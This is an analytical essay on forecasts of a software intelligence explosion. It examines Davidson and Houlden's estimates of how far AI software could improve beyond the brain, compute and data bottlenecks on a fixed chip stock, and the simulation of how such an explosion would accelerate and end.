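One way to estimate the upward gain is to calculate how much computation a brain would need to match Chinchilla's loss, since Chinchilla used roughly a human lifetime's computation with the right balance of model size and data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a brain of the same size would need about 200 times as much experience, or more than 6,000 years. The computation would rise by the same factor, so the upward gain would be about 2.3 OOMs, half the downward figure. If the brain also grew in proportion to its experience, the gain would be about 4.6 OOMs, but most of the extra computation would go into synapses it hardly needs.

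The idea behind the undertraining factor is sound, because a learner that isn't limited to one lifetime can probably find a balance of size and data that needs less compute. But the calculation can't establish whether the gain is a factor of 10 or 100,000. Davidson and Houlden were right to use such a wide range, though its upper end is slightly higher than even their own calculation supports. Leaving the factor out would reduce the sum of the seven factors from 4–14 OOMs to 3–9.

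### Double counting

Several of the factors overlap, as Davidson and Houlden suspected. They count the fact that each synapse responds only to what happens near it as a biological constraint, but a rule that adjusts the whole network at once is also a better learning algorithm. If very clever people are clever because of better learning algorithms or weaker biological constraints, including human variation as a separate factor counts one of those factors twice. Relevance and quality overlap too, because a good teacher leaves out what the student doesn't need. Better coordination lets a team do more research, but that isn't an improvement in training efficiency, and the paper doesn't explain how to convert one into the other.

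To test how much double counting could matter, suppose relevance is entirely part of data quality, and biological constraints, human variation and learning algorithms are all the same gain. Counting only the largest range in each group leaves undertraining, data quality, biological constraints and coordination. The high ends then add up to 5 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 = 10.5 OOMs, close to the 10 that Davidson and Houlden chose, but the low ends add up to only 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.5. Double counting would therefore be a reason to lower both ends of the range, but Davidson and Houlden lowered only the top.

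The overlap is probably not complete, so 2.5 OOMs is too pessimistic, but the overlap does mean that 4 OOMs isn't a safe minimum. The original sum also assumes that each factor contributes at least 3x, although any of them could contribute nothing, for instance if AI chips constrain algorithms as much as biology does.

### All the low ends or all the high ends

The total is 4 OOMs only if every factor is at the bottom of its range, and 14 only if every factor is at the top. If the factors were independent, some would probably be high and others low. Treating every value in each range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale then gives an average total of 9 OOMs, with a 90% chance that the total falls between about 7 and 11.

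The guesses are probably not independent, though. Someone who overestimates how easily software could beat the brain in one way is likely to overestimate the other ways too, and the same two people chose all seven ranges. A wide range is therefore reasonable. Cutting only the top end is harder to justify, because it moves the middle of the range from 9 OOMs to 7. Without the cut, the total from ASARA to the limit would centre on 13 OOMs instead of 11. The cut reflects a judgment that the gains overlap or that the guesses are too high, and it changes the total about as much as a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's computation would.

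### The dispute over the top of the range

When Davidson posted the paper on LessWrong, it gave the sum of the high ends as 12 OOMs. A reader recalculated the sum as 14, and Davidson corrected it but kept 10 as the top of the range in the main results.

The same reader wasn't convinced that 14 is so extreme, because the estimate is about the limits of what any technology could achieve, and we have hardly any experience of such limits. For comparison, the reader noted that the cost of transistors improved by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005, but admitted that this example was somewhat cherry-picked. The reader also pointed out that the paper put the relevance of data at "at least" 3–10, so the high ends might sum to more than 14.

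Davidson thought the transistor example was good, but replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. The software estimate starts at the brain, so it concerns how far technology can go beyond evolution. He suggested energy efficiency as a better comparison, and calculated that ordinary computing could become about 6 OOMs more efficient than the brain before reaching a physical limit. This makes 14 OOMs look high, but not absurdly so. However, energy use and learning differ so much that we can't learn much about software from the comparison.

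Davidson also ran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 OOMs, allowing 2 extra in case some of the ranges were too low. This made the most dramatic explosions more likely and hardly changed the chance of a moderate one. He thought 16 was reasonable, though it seemed too high to him.

### Why not three million?

The critic who found the model too detailed for its evidence also asked why the individual ranges stop where they do. For example, if better data could make learning 300 times more efficient, the critic saw no reason why it couldn't make it 3,000 or three million times more efficient. The known laws of physics barely restrict the answer, and the critic found nothing in the paper that made the larger numbers less likely. The same objection applies to the factor of 3–30 for better learning algorithms.

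Davidson conceded much of this. He said he had asked various people how software could improve on the brain and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the results. The range for learning algorithms was a catch-all for improvements nobody had thought of, which he added after a reviewer pointed out that there could be others. He agreed that the real uncertainty is much larger than the range in his simulation. He added warnings to the paper, including one that biological constraints and learning algorithms could each yield a larger gain than the top of its range.

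He still thought the paper offers some evidence about the limit, however. Readers can check the reasoning behind some of the factors, such as undertraining and human variation. He argued that even the guesses are some evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain, but they turned up several. He also thought that a week of research and interviews with experts could improve the estimate substantially, which suggests that little work has gone into it so far.

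A third reader had a more fundamental doubt, suspecting that any estimate of the distance to the limit would be almost circular. That distance determines whether an explosion produces slightly better software engineers or something close to a god, and estimating it requires already knowing a great deal about the nature of intelligence and computation. People who believe that minds far beyond ours are possible will guess large factors, then take them as confirmation of their belief.

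This objection is strongest against the top of the range. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so one of them must be the best, but we can't infer from this how good it is. The seven factors don't rule out a limit 20 OOMs above the brain. The bottom of the range is less circular because it rests on specific handicaps we can observe. People die before learning everything they could, and they spend most of their time on other things. These facts are good evidence that software could beat the brain's efficiency by some large factor, but weak evidence about where the improvement would end.

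### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt made a similar guess about the computation needed to run AI systems. He thinks AI could be between 10^2 and 10^7 times more efficient than the brain at tasks such as coding and engineering, though its advantage at processing video would probably be smaller. His example uses 10^4, which would raise the number of minds that one H100 could run from ten to 100,000.

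Like Davidson and Houlden, he argues that AI can train on far more than one lifetime of experience, and that the brain is hampered by noise, limited memory and mostly local connections. He adds that AI is already much better than people at many parts of these tasks, and that the brain devotes much of its effort to processing sight and sound, which helps little with writing code. Clever people also seem to need less thought for a given task, so a more intelligent AI might use less computation. These reasons explain why the advantage should be largest for work like coding, which evolution never prepared people for, and smaller for abilities that brains have had hundreds of millions of years to refine.

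Greenblatt's range is 2–7 OOMs of runtime efficiency. By the square-root rule, this would correspond to 4–14 OOMs of training efficiency, the same range as the sum of the seven factors before the cut. The match is mostly a coincidence, because the rule describes how language models scale and Greenblatt was thinking of particular tasks. He also gave feedback on the Forethought paper, so the two estimates aren't fully independent. If AI research is mostly coding and engineering, his estimate somewhat supports a large gain beyond the brain, but his highest figure is 100,000 times his lowest, so the estimate does little to narrow the range.

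## Whether the software gains can be reached on a fixed chip stock

Davidson and Houlden estimate that the software limit is 6–16 OOMs above ASARA, but a company can only approach that limit if its researchers find the necessary methods. AI companies have made all their software progress so far while rapidly adding chips. If much of that progress depended on the extra chips, it would slow down on a fixed chip stock, and an intelligence explosion might end long before it neared the limit.

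### How fast software has improved

The guess that software improves about tenfold a year comes from Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI's newsletter. The estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

Some researchers pick a level of capability and plot how the computation needed to reach it has fallen over time. Companies rarely publish their training computation and benchmarks go out of date quickly, so these trend lines often pass through only a handful of models. This can make them misleading. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the computation. A line through just these two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or about 240-million-fold a year, which is absurd.

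Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, which uses more data but needs more assumptions. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, an assumption Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that real progress could therefore be as much as nine times slower than their estimate. Nearly all the estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that come after a model's first long training run (pretraining).

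Ho still thinks that software improves several-fold each year, because different methods agree on that much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a slower figure for one fixed target. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700, which is 2.8 OOMs in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure covers only reductions in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and only for a very small model.

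### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have increased about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models aren't that different in design. One possible explanation is that some inventions become more valuable as training runs get bigger, in which case companies would have gained more and more from a few old inventions just by adding chips.

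The main evidence for this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs, the transformer, which is behind today's language models, and the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. They then compared how much computation each design needed to reach the same loss. At a loss that the transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation. At a lower loss, which takes the transformer about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

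Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for other improvements. They found a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The first version of the paper reported a gain of more than 20,000-fold, partly because it was for a larger run of 10^23 FLOP.

Measured in orders of magnitude, two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Chinchilla's balance of model size and data, which replaced OpenAI's earlier advice to use larger models and less data, contributed a factor of 3.7. The other improvements were small, and most contributed less than a factor of 2 each. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains.

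The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training computation because its loss falls faster. In the fitted curves, the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training computation. The transformer can therefore match an LSTM's loss with less computation, and setting the two losses equal shows that this saving grows as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's computation. Each tenfold rise in C multiplies the saving by 1.9. To make the saving ten times larger, a company would need nearly 4,000 times as much computation, which it can't get on a fixed chip stock. It would keep the gains it already had, but further progress would have to come from new inventions.

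These gains are also larger when a company uses them to train a better model than when it uses them to match an older model with less computation. According to the fitted curves, a transformer needs about 360 times less computation to match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much computation to match a transformer trained with that amount. If a future invention is scale-dependent in the same way, the usual measurements will understate its value to a company that keeps its data centres at full size.

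### Progress at constant computation

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, James Tillman uses the first version of the paper to calculate how fast software would have improved if training runs had never grown. With growing training runs, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, with nearly all of that coming from the switch to transformers. The doubling time would have been 13 months instead of 7.

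Tillman suspects that scale matters even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, give a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites other studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing as computation increased.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared old and new software directly. They trained models with at most 10^19 FLOP, using combinations of public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, the improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years.

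That is about 0.2 OOMs a year, and Tillman's figure is a little under 0.3. Davidson and Houlden assume software has contributed 0.5, so progress at constant computation may have been only about half as fast as they think. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data probably won't prevent an explosion, but concedes that a halving of this kind very plausibly could.

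The results also suggest that separate gains don't fully multiply. Patel and Han's gains of 12x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x, but the combined gain was 15x. Gundlach and colleagues' individual improvements would multiply to 21.7x, but together they gave 7.9x. This is another reason to suspect that Davidson and Houlden's seven gains beyond the brain overlap.

However, all of this evidence comes from small models. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their curves to transformers with at most 29 million parameters, then extrapolated over four or five orders of magnitude of compute. The total gain would be 485-fold if the difference in slope between the LSTM and transformer curves were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap.

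Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data quality and left out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. Ho points out that AI kept improving in the year before his review without much growth in training computation. Scale-dependent gains can't easily explain that improvement, but he thinks better data probably can.

Tillman also gives a reason why an explosion could go faster than the past suggests. Each new scale of computation may make new methods worthwhile, and a company that has only just built its largest data centres will have tried few of them. An explosion could then begin with a large backlog of undiscovered improvements. This is plausible, but the backlog would eventually run out, and on a fixed chip stock there would be no larger scale to replenish it.

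Software may still have room to improve. If people learn with far less computation than it takes to train ASARA, methods much better than today's should work with the computing power the company already has. It's less clear that the company could find those methods without more chips.

### The experiment bottleneck

AI research requires experiments, which take computation. ASARA would greatly increase research labour, but on a fixed chip stock it wouldn't increase the computation available for experiments. It might even reduce that computation, since the AI systems doing the research also need chips to run on.

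Economists often describe this kind of problem with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is the computation used for experiments, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets how much each input counts, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Enough labour can make up for any shortage of computation if ρ is positive, but not if ρ is negative.

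For example, suppose the weights are equal, ρ is −0.2, and K, L and F are all 1 today. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, leaving only the computation term, so F approaches (1/2)^(−5) = 32. No number of AI researchers could make research go more than about 30 times as fast as it does today.

| Research labour compared with today | Research effort compared with today |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 times |
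| 900 times (ASARA) | 10 times |
| 1 million times | 24 times |
| Unlimited | 32 times |

The result is very sensitive to ρ. At −0.1 the maximum would be about 1,000, and at −0.5 it would be only 4.

This cap limits the speed of research, not how far software can improve, because the company can keep doing research at 32 times today's pace indefinitely. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, limiting the speed can in practice limit how far software improves too. Suppose all the research done so far equals two years of work at today's pace, and software improves in proportion to cumulative research. The first year at 32 times the pace would then multiply cumulative research by 17, a gain of 1.2 OOMs. The second year would add only 0.3 OOMs, and ten years would give 2.2 in total. Reaching even 6 OOMs would take about 60,000 years. If software instead improved with the square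 of cumulative research, 6 OOMs would take about 60 years, which is still too slow for an intelligence explosion.

### Whether labour can replace computation

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best available attempt to measure this. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, σ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. The two can replace each other fairly easily if σ is above 1, but each needs the other if σ is below 1.

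Whitfill and Wu studied data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that computation and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 2.6, which would mean that a fixed chip stock does not cap the speed of research.

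But training runs also grew a lot during those years. If researchers need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, each experiment became more expensive even though operations became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw computation, their estimate of σ fell to −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

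So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it effectively means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

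Newer papers haven't resolved the disagreement. Tadepalli mentions that computation for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, citing Whitfill and Wu, but leaves the issue out of the model. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Whitfill and Wu, and ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models. Researchers could use those numbers to estimate σ much better.

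Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate whether AI progress could currently accelerate without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents came out, which is below the threshold, but they think it has been rising.

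### Erdil and Barnett's objection

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two AI forecasters who have worked at Epoch AI, expect computation to be such a severe bottleneck that a software explosion would last no more than about one OOM. This could happen if experiments cap research effort, as in the earlier example, where the first OOM comes quickly and the next takes many times longer. If they are right, most of the 6–16 OOMs will be out of reach until companies get more chips.

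Daniel Eth and Davidson argue that AI researchers could get around the bottleneck in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) They suggest several ways to do so:

- Better software makes experiments cheaper. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that level.
- Researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation.
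- AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the important results are in.
- Research could move towards methods that need less computation, such as fine-tuning, prompting and the tools built around a model.

The argument that experiments will need less compute is the most important one, because this could remove the cap. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers. But this only works if experiments on older models are good enough. If researchers need to experiment on models like the current best one, and the company uses better software to make that model more capable, each experiment takes as much compute as before. Whitfill and Wu make the same point about near-frontier experiments. Experiments come to need less compute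 through downward gains, which achieve the same capability with less compute, but an explosion consists mostly of upward gains, which achieve more capability with the same compute.

Small experiments have a similar problem. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, a scale-dependent improvement may look unimpressive in a small test. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight old chips, which was enough to see that transformers scale better than LSTMs. They had the benefit of hindsight and couldn't tell precisely how large the advantage would become. Still, AI researchers could run an enormous number of tests like that and save large experiments for the most promising ideas.

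The claim that AI could choose better experiments is harder to evaluate. Human researchers surely waste some computation on bad ideas and bugs, but nobody has measured how much, and a researcher who never made a mistake would still have to run some experiments. Avoiding waste could give a large one-time improvement, but it couldn't keep raising the number of useful experiments forever.

Eth and Davidson acknowledge that these workarounds could slow progress, and that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements each time computation grew, which wouldn't be possible with a fixed chip stock. They therefore lower their estimate of how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, from 1–4 to 0.5–2. Because the value must be above 1 for an explosion, they go from thinking an explosion is likely to being quite unsure.

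Ho expects strong bottlenecks, and his review made him think a software explosion was less likely than he had before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something like 5 OOMs of software progress in a year. Erdil and Barnett's upper limit of one OOM seems too confident, given how little anyone knows about σ. But their objection is a good reason not to assume that an explosion would use all of the 6–16 OOMs of room.

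### Whether AI would run out of data

Training also requires data, and a company could run short of good data even with plenty of chips. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on messy web text, but they now filter it heavily and add synthetic data written by AI models. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, though. If he's right about data, the scale-dependence argument is weaker, but an explosion would depend more on finding ways to keep improving the data.

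Forethought divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage, and doesn't expect quantity to matter much. Better software needs less data as well as less computation, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. With a fixed chip stock, training runs also don't grow, so they don't need ever more data.

Quality is a more serious problem. So far, companies have improved their data mostly by collecting the best existing human work or paying experts to produce more. Patel and Han point out that most of the datasets they tested are selections from the same web scrapes, and more careful selection can only help so much. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have to make its own training data. It could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the answer, or invent difficult tasks whose solutions it can check. Both methods use compute, so on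 a fixed chip stock they would compete with experiments.

Forethought thinks this would slow each step of an explosion but wouldn't stop the steps from getting faster. If every step takes 50% longer, a step that would have been faster than the last one still will be. But the percentage could grow from step to step, for example if answers become harder to check as the problems get further beyond what people can do. In that case, progress might stop accelerating.

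Coverage means having data about the right things. Today's AI learned how transformers work from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. If AI invents something to replace the transformer, nobody will have written about it yet. The AI might be worse at research with its own invention than it was with the old design, at least until it had generated enough examples to learn from. Forethought expects AI to overcome this by learning from fewer examples, as people do, and would be surprised if data problems made an explosion take more than twice as long. That seems plausible late in an explosion, when AI may learn as efficiently as a person. Early on, AI would have to solve the problem while it still learned much less efficiently than the people it had replaced.

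## How a software limit slows and ends an explosion

Even if the software limit is far away, progress could start slowing long before AI reaches it. Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how soon that would happen and how much progress would come first. It begins when a company puts ASARA to work on a fixed stock of chips, and it assumes that the company never pauses for safety checks or legal review, or to let people catch up. The core of the simulation is four lines of code, so it's easy to rework by hand. They don't print the figures for a single median run, so the figures below are recalculated from their equations and code.

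### The equation for software growth

The simulation starts from a standard economic model of research:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β), with R = L^α × C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort, which combines research labour (L) with computation for experiments (C). The constant a sets the starting speed. C stays fixed because the company gets no new chips, but L grows in proportion to S because AI does all the research. The three exponents have these median values:

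- α = 0.5 is the weight of labour relative to experiments.
- λ = 0.6 reflects the fact that researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for its value.
- β = 0.25 reflects how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to S^(λα − β). When software doubles, labour doubles too, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23. But new improvements are now harder to find, which slows research by a factor of 2^0.25, or 1.19. Software therefore grows 3.5% faster than before, and the next doubling takes slightly less time.

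Davidson and Houlden reduce the three exponents to two numbers, p = λα and r = λα/β, which gives a rule for how long each doubling takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Each doubling takes less time than the last if the returns to software research, r, are above 1, and more time if r is below 1. A second parameter, p, measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to extra labour, so it determines how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. The median values are r = 1.2 and p = 0.3.

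In the equation, more labour can always make up for having fewer experiments, so the equation leaves out the cap on research speed that a CES function can produce.

### Adding a ceiling

Davidson and Houlden cap growth by subtracting the same amount from r every time software doubles. They choose the amount so that r reaches zero at the effective limit. After half the doublings needed to reach the limit, r is half its starting value.

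They measure software in units of research labour, so a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. A doubling of training efficiency counts as about two doublings of software, because it makes the AI more capable as well as cheaper to run. They assume that training efficiency has recently doubled every six months, so software has doubled every three months, or four times a year. Software accounts for only half of AI progress, so matching a year of overall progress through software alone takes eight doublings. The median distance to the limit, 11 years of progress, is therefore 88 doublings.

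The paper's wording could also mean 44 doublings, but that reading wouldn't fit its results. Even the longest distance to the limit, 16 years, would then be only 64 doublings, or eight years of progress. Yet about a fifth of the simulated explosions achieve ten years of progress.

### Where the estimate of r comes from

Davidson and Houlden start with a measurement from computer vision and adjust it five times.

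| r | Adjustment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | None | In Epoch AI's data on computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the number of researchers doubled |
| 2.8 | Times 2 | More efficient training also produces more capable AI |
| 4 | Times 1.45 | The data leave out fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after pretraining |
| 3 | Minus a quarter | The computation available for experiments would stop growing |
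| 1.7 | Times 9/16 | Researchers would have no new scale of hardware to find easy improvements on |
| 1.2 | Minus 0.5 | Returns will have worsened by the time ASARA arrives |

The adjustments are large compared with the distance between 1.2 and 1, the value at which progress stops accelerating. The doubling for more capable AI, for example, is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Davidson later found that his median assumptions imply research would go four times as fast after a tenfold rise in effective compute. He got only 2.2 times when he used a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates instead. This lower figure may be too low, because Greenblatt assumed that some of the gain would go into more copies and faster thinking. But if it's right, the median r would be about 1 or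 lower, and the typical explosion would never accelerate.

The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown's study at OpenAI found 16 months for a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden use the second figure to represent progress without new hardware. They acknowledge that this isn't quite right, because the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, and progress with a fixed stock of hardware might be slightly faster.

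The last adjustment already depends on how far software is from its limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that the limit is about 10 OOMs away and that r falls in equal steps to zero at the limit, so each OOM of progress lowers r by a tenth of 1.7, or 0.17. They expect about three OOMs of software progress by 2030, which lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2. Those three OOMs would lower r to 0.85 if the limit were only 6 OOMs away, and to about 1.4 if it were 20 OOMs away.

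A nearby limit should therefore both lower r at the start and make it fall faster afterwards. In the simulation it only makes r fall faster, because Davidson and Houlden draw the initial r and the distance to the limit independently. Linking them would probably make both very small and very large explosions more common.

As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from runtime efficiency alone, which avoids guessing how much more capable AI is worth, and get 1–2. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for general problem solvers, with 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for a kind of logic puzzle. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that earlier estimates leave a substantial chance that r is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but argues that these estimates rest on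 weak data and badly specified models. It recommends targeted experiments instead. That seems right, since further adjustments to the same computer vision data won't show whether r is above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4–3.6 and treat equal ratios as equally likely. This puts about 58% of the probability above 1, which is why they say progress will "probably" accelerate.

### The first jump in speed

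The simulation also needs to know how much faster research goes on the day ASARA takes over. ASARA multiplies research labour by 900, but the speed of research rises by much less, because the company can't run 900 times as many experiments. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates:

- Five AI researchers, asked directly about the total speed-up, gave answers that imply software progress would go about 10 times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28.
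- The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, asked researchers how much slower they would be with a tenth of the computation. The answer was about 40% slower, from which the forecasters derived a speed-up of 21.
- The equation above gives 15. Thirty times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having each think 30 times as fast adds a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5.

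They settled on a range of 2–32 with a median of 8, lower than any of these figures, because weaker AI systems will have made some of the easy improvements before ASARA arrives. This adjustment is sensible, but a survey of five people doesn't justify much confidence in any number.

A larger initial speed-up makes all later progress faster but doesn't change whether progress accelerates. If the speed-up is 16 instead of 8, software follows the same path in half the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds the same in its simplest model, where more productive research speeds up progress without making it self-amplifying. Rapid progress after ASARA therefore wouldn't be good evidence that r is above 1.

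### The median explosion

With a speed-up of 8, software that used to double every three months doubles every 11 days. This equals four years of overall progress per year. With r = 1.2, p = 0.3 and room for 88 doublings, the code then gives the following path.

| Software doublings | Years of overall progress | r | Pace compared with the start | Time since ASARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |
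| 15 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 5 months |
| 30 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 9 months |
| 44 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 19 months |
| 49 | 6.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 29 months |
| 60 | 7.5 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 14 years |

Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, a sixth of the way to the limit. By then the pace of software progress has risen by about a third. It returns to its starting value after roughly 29 doublings and falls to about a quarter of that value halfway to the limit. After 49 doublings, software improves more slowly than when people did the research. The 71st doubling would take well over 300 years.

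The first year brings about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of overall progress. If the pace had stayed constant after the first jump, it would have brought 4 years, so the feedback loop adds only about a tenth to that. In this run, nearly all the extra progress comes from the sudden increase in labour, and software does not get close to its limit on any relevant timescale. The distance to the limit still matters because it determines how quickly r falls.

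Other values of r change the outcome a lot. With r = 0.8, progress slows from the start, but the first year still produces about 2.1 years of progress at the recent rate. With r = 2.4, the company gets ten years of progress in less than six months.

### How high the pace can go

There is a simple formula for the peak. Each doubling of software doubles the pace p(1 − 1/r) times. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is D doublings away, then after n doublings r is r₀(1 − n/D). It reaches 1 when n = D(1 − 1/r₀), and the pace peaks there. Adding up all the changes until that point, treated as a smooth curve, gives:

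log₂(peak pace / starting pace) = pD[1 − (1 + ln r₀)/r₀]

In the median case, the right-hand side is 0.3 × 88 × [1 − 1.182/1.2] = 0.39, so the pace peaks at 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times its starting value. The code gives a slightly higher 1.33 because it lowers r only after each complete doubling. With r₀ = 2.4, the formula gives a 55-fold rise and the code gives a 58-fold rise.

Doubling r thus raises the peak from about 1.3 to 55. The formula also shows when the distance to the limit matters:

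| Starting r | 6 years of room | 11 years of room | 16 years of room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2.4 | 9 times | 55 times | 340 times |

The distance to the software limit greatly affects how fast progress becomes if r is well above 1, but if r is barely above 1, the pace hardly rises even when the limit is very distant. Whether the limit is 6 or 16 OOMs away is therefore important only if r is high.

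The largest of these peaks aren't realistic, because the simulation doesn't cap the speed of progress. At 58 times the starting pace, software would double about every five hours and effective compute about every nine. Forethought guesses that, even in theory, effective compute could double no faster than about once a day.

### Results across all the guesses

Because the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the limit are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing new values for them each time. They counted how often an explosion produced several years' worth of AI progress, at the recent overall rate, within one year or four months.

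| Years of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

They round these figures to one digit and say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that AI progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace over a year and could possibly exceed 10 times, but won't reach 30 times without a radically new kind of AI, because thirty years of progress would need about 30 OOMs of room, far more than even their highest estimate.

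The one-year results depend heavily on the guess about the initial speed-up. Three years of overall progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. On Davidson and Houlden's range, there's a 60% chance that the first jump alone is at least that large. Ten years of progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the chance of a first jump that large is 17%. So if the pace stayed constant after the first jump, with no ceiling, the results would be close to the simulation's 57% and 18%. Over a full year, the runs that the feedback loop speeds up roughly balance the runs in which progress slows down.

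Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Ten years of progress in four months would require software to improve 60 times as fast as before, which is above the range for the first jump. The simulation's 12% chance of this therefore comes entirely from runs in which progress accelerates after that jump.

### Changing the simulation

Davidson and Houlden tested two other versions, one of which adds the time needed to train new models from scratch. A three-month training run would delay an explosion in which software doubles every few days, so the company uses some of its software improvements to make training faster. Every time the pace of progress doubles, the duration of training has to halve. Progress therefore speeds up less quickly, but it also slows down less quickly, because the company can let training take longer again. The results barely change. The chance of ten years of progress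 in one year is 19% instead of 17%, a difference that may not be meaningful.

In the other version, ASARA arrives gradually rather than suddenly. AI speeds up software research by 10% at first, and the speed-up grows to its full value over five years. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, and the chance of ten years of progress in four months rises to 24%. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year is 59%, about the same as before.

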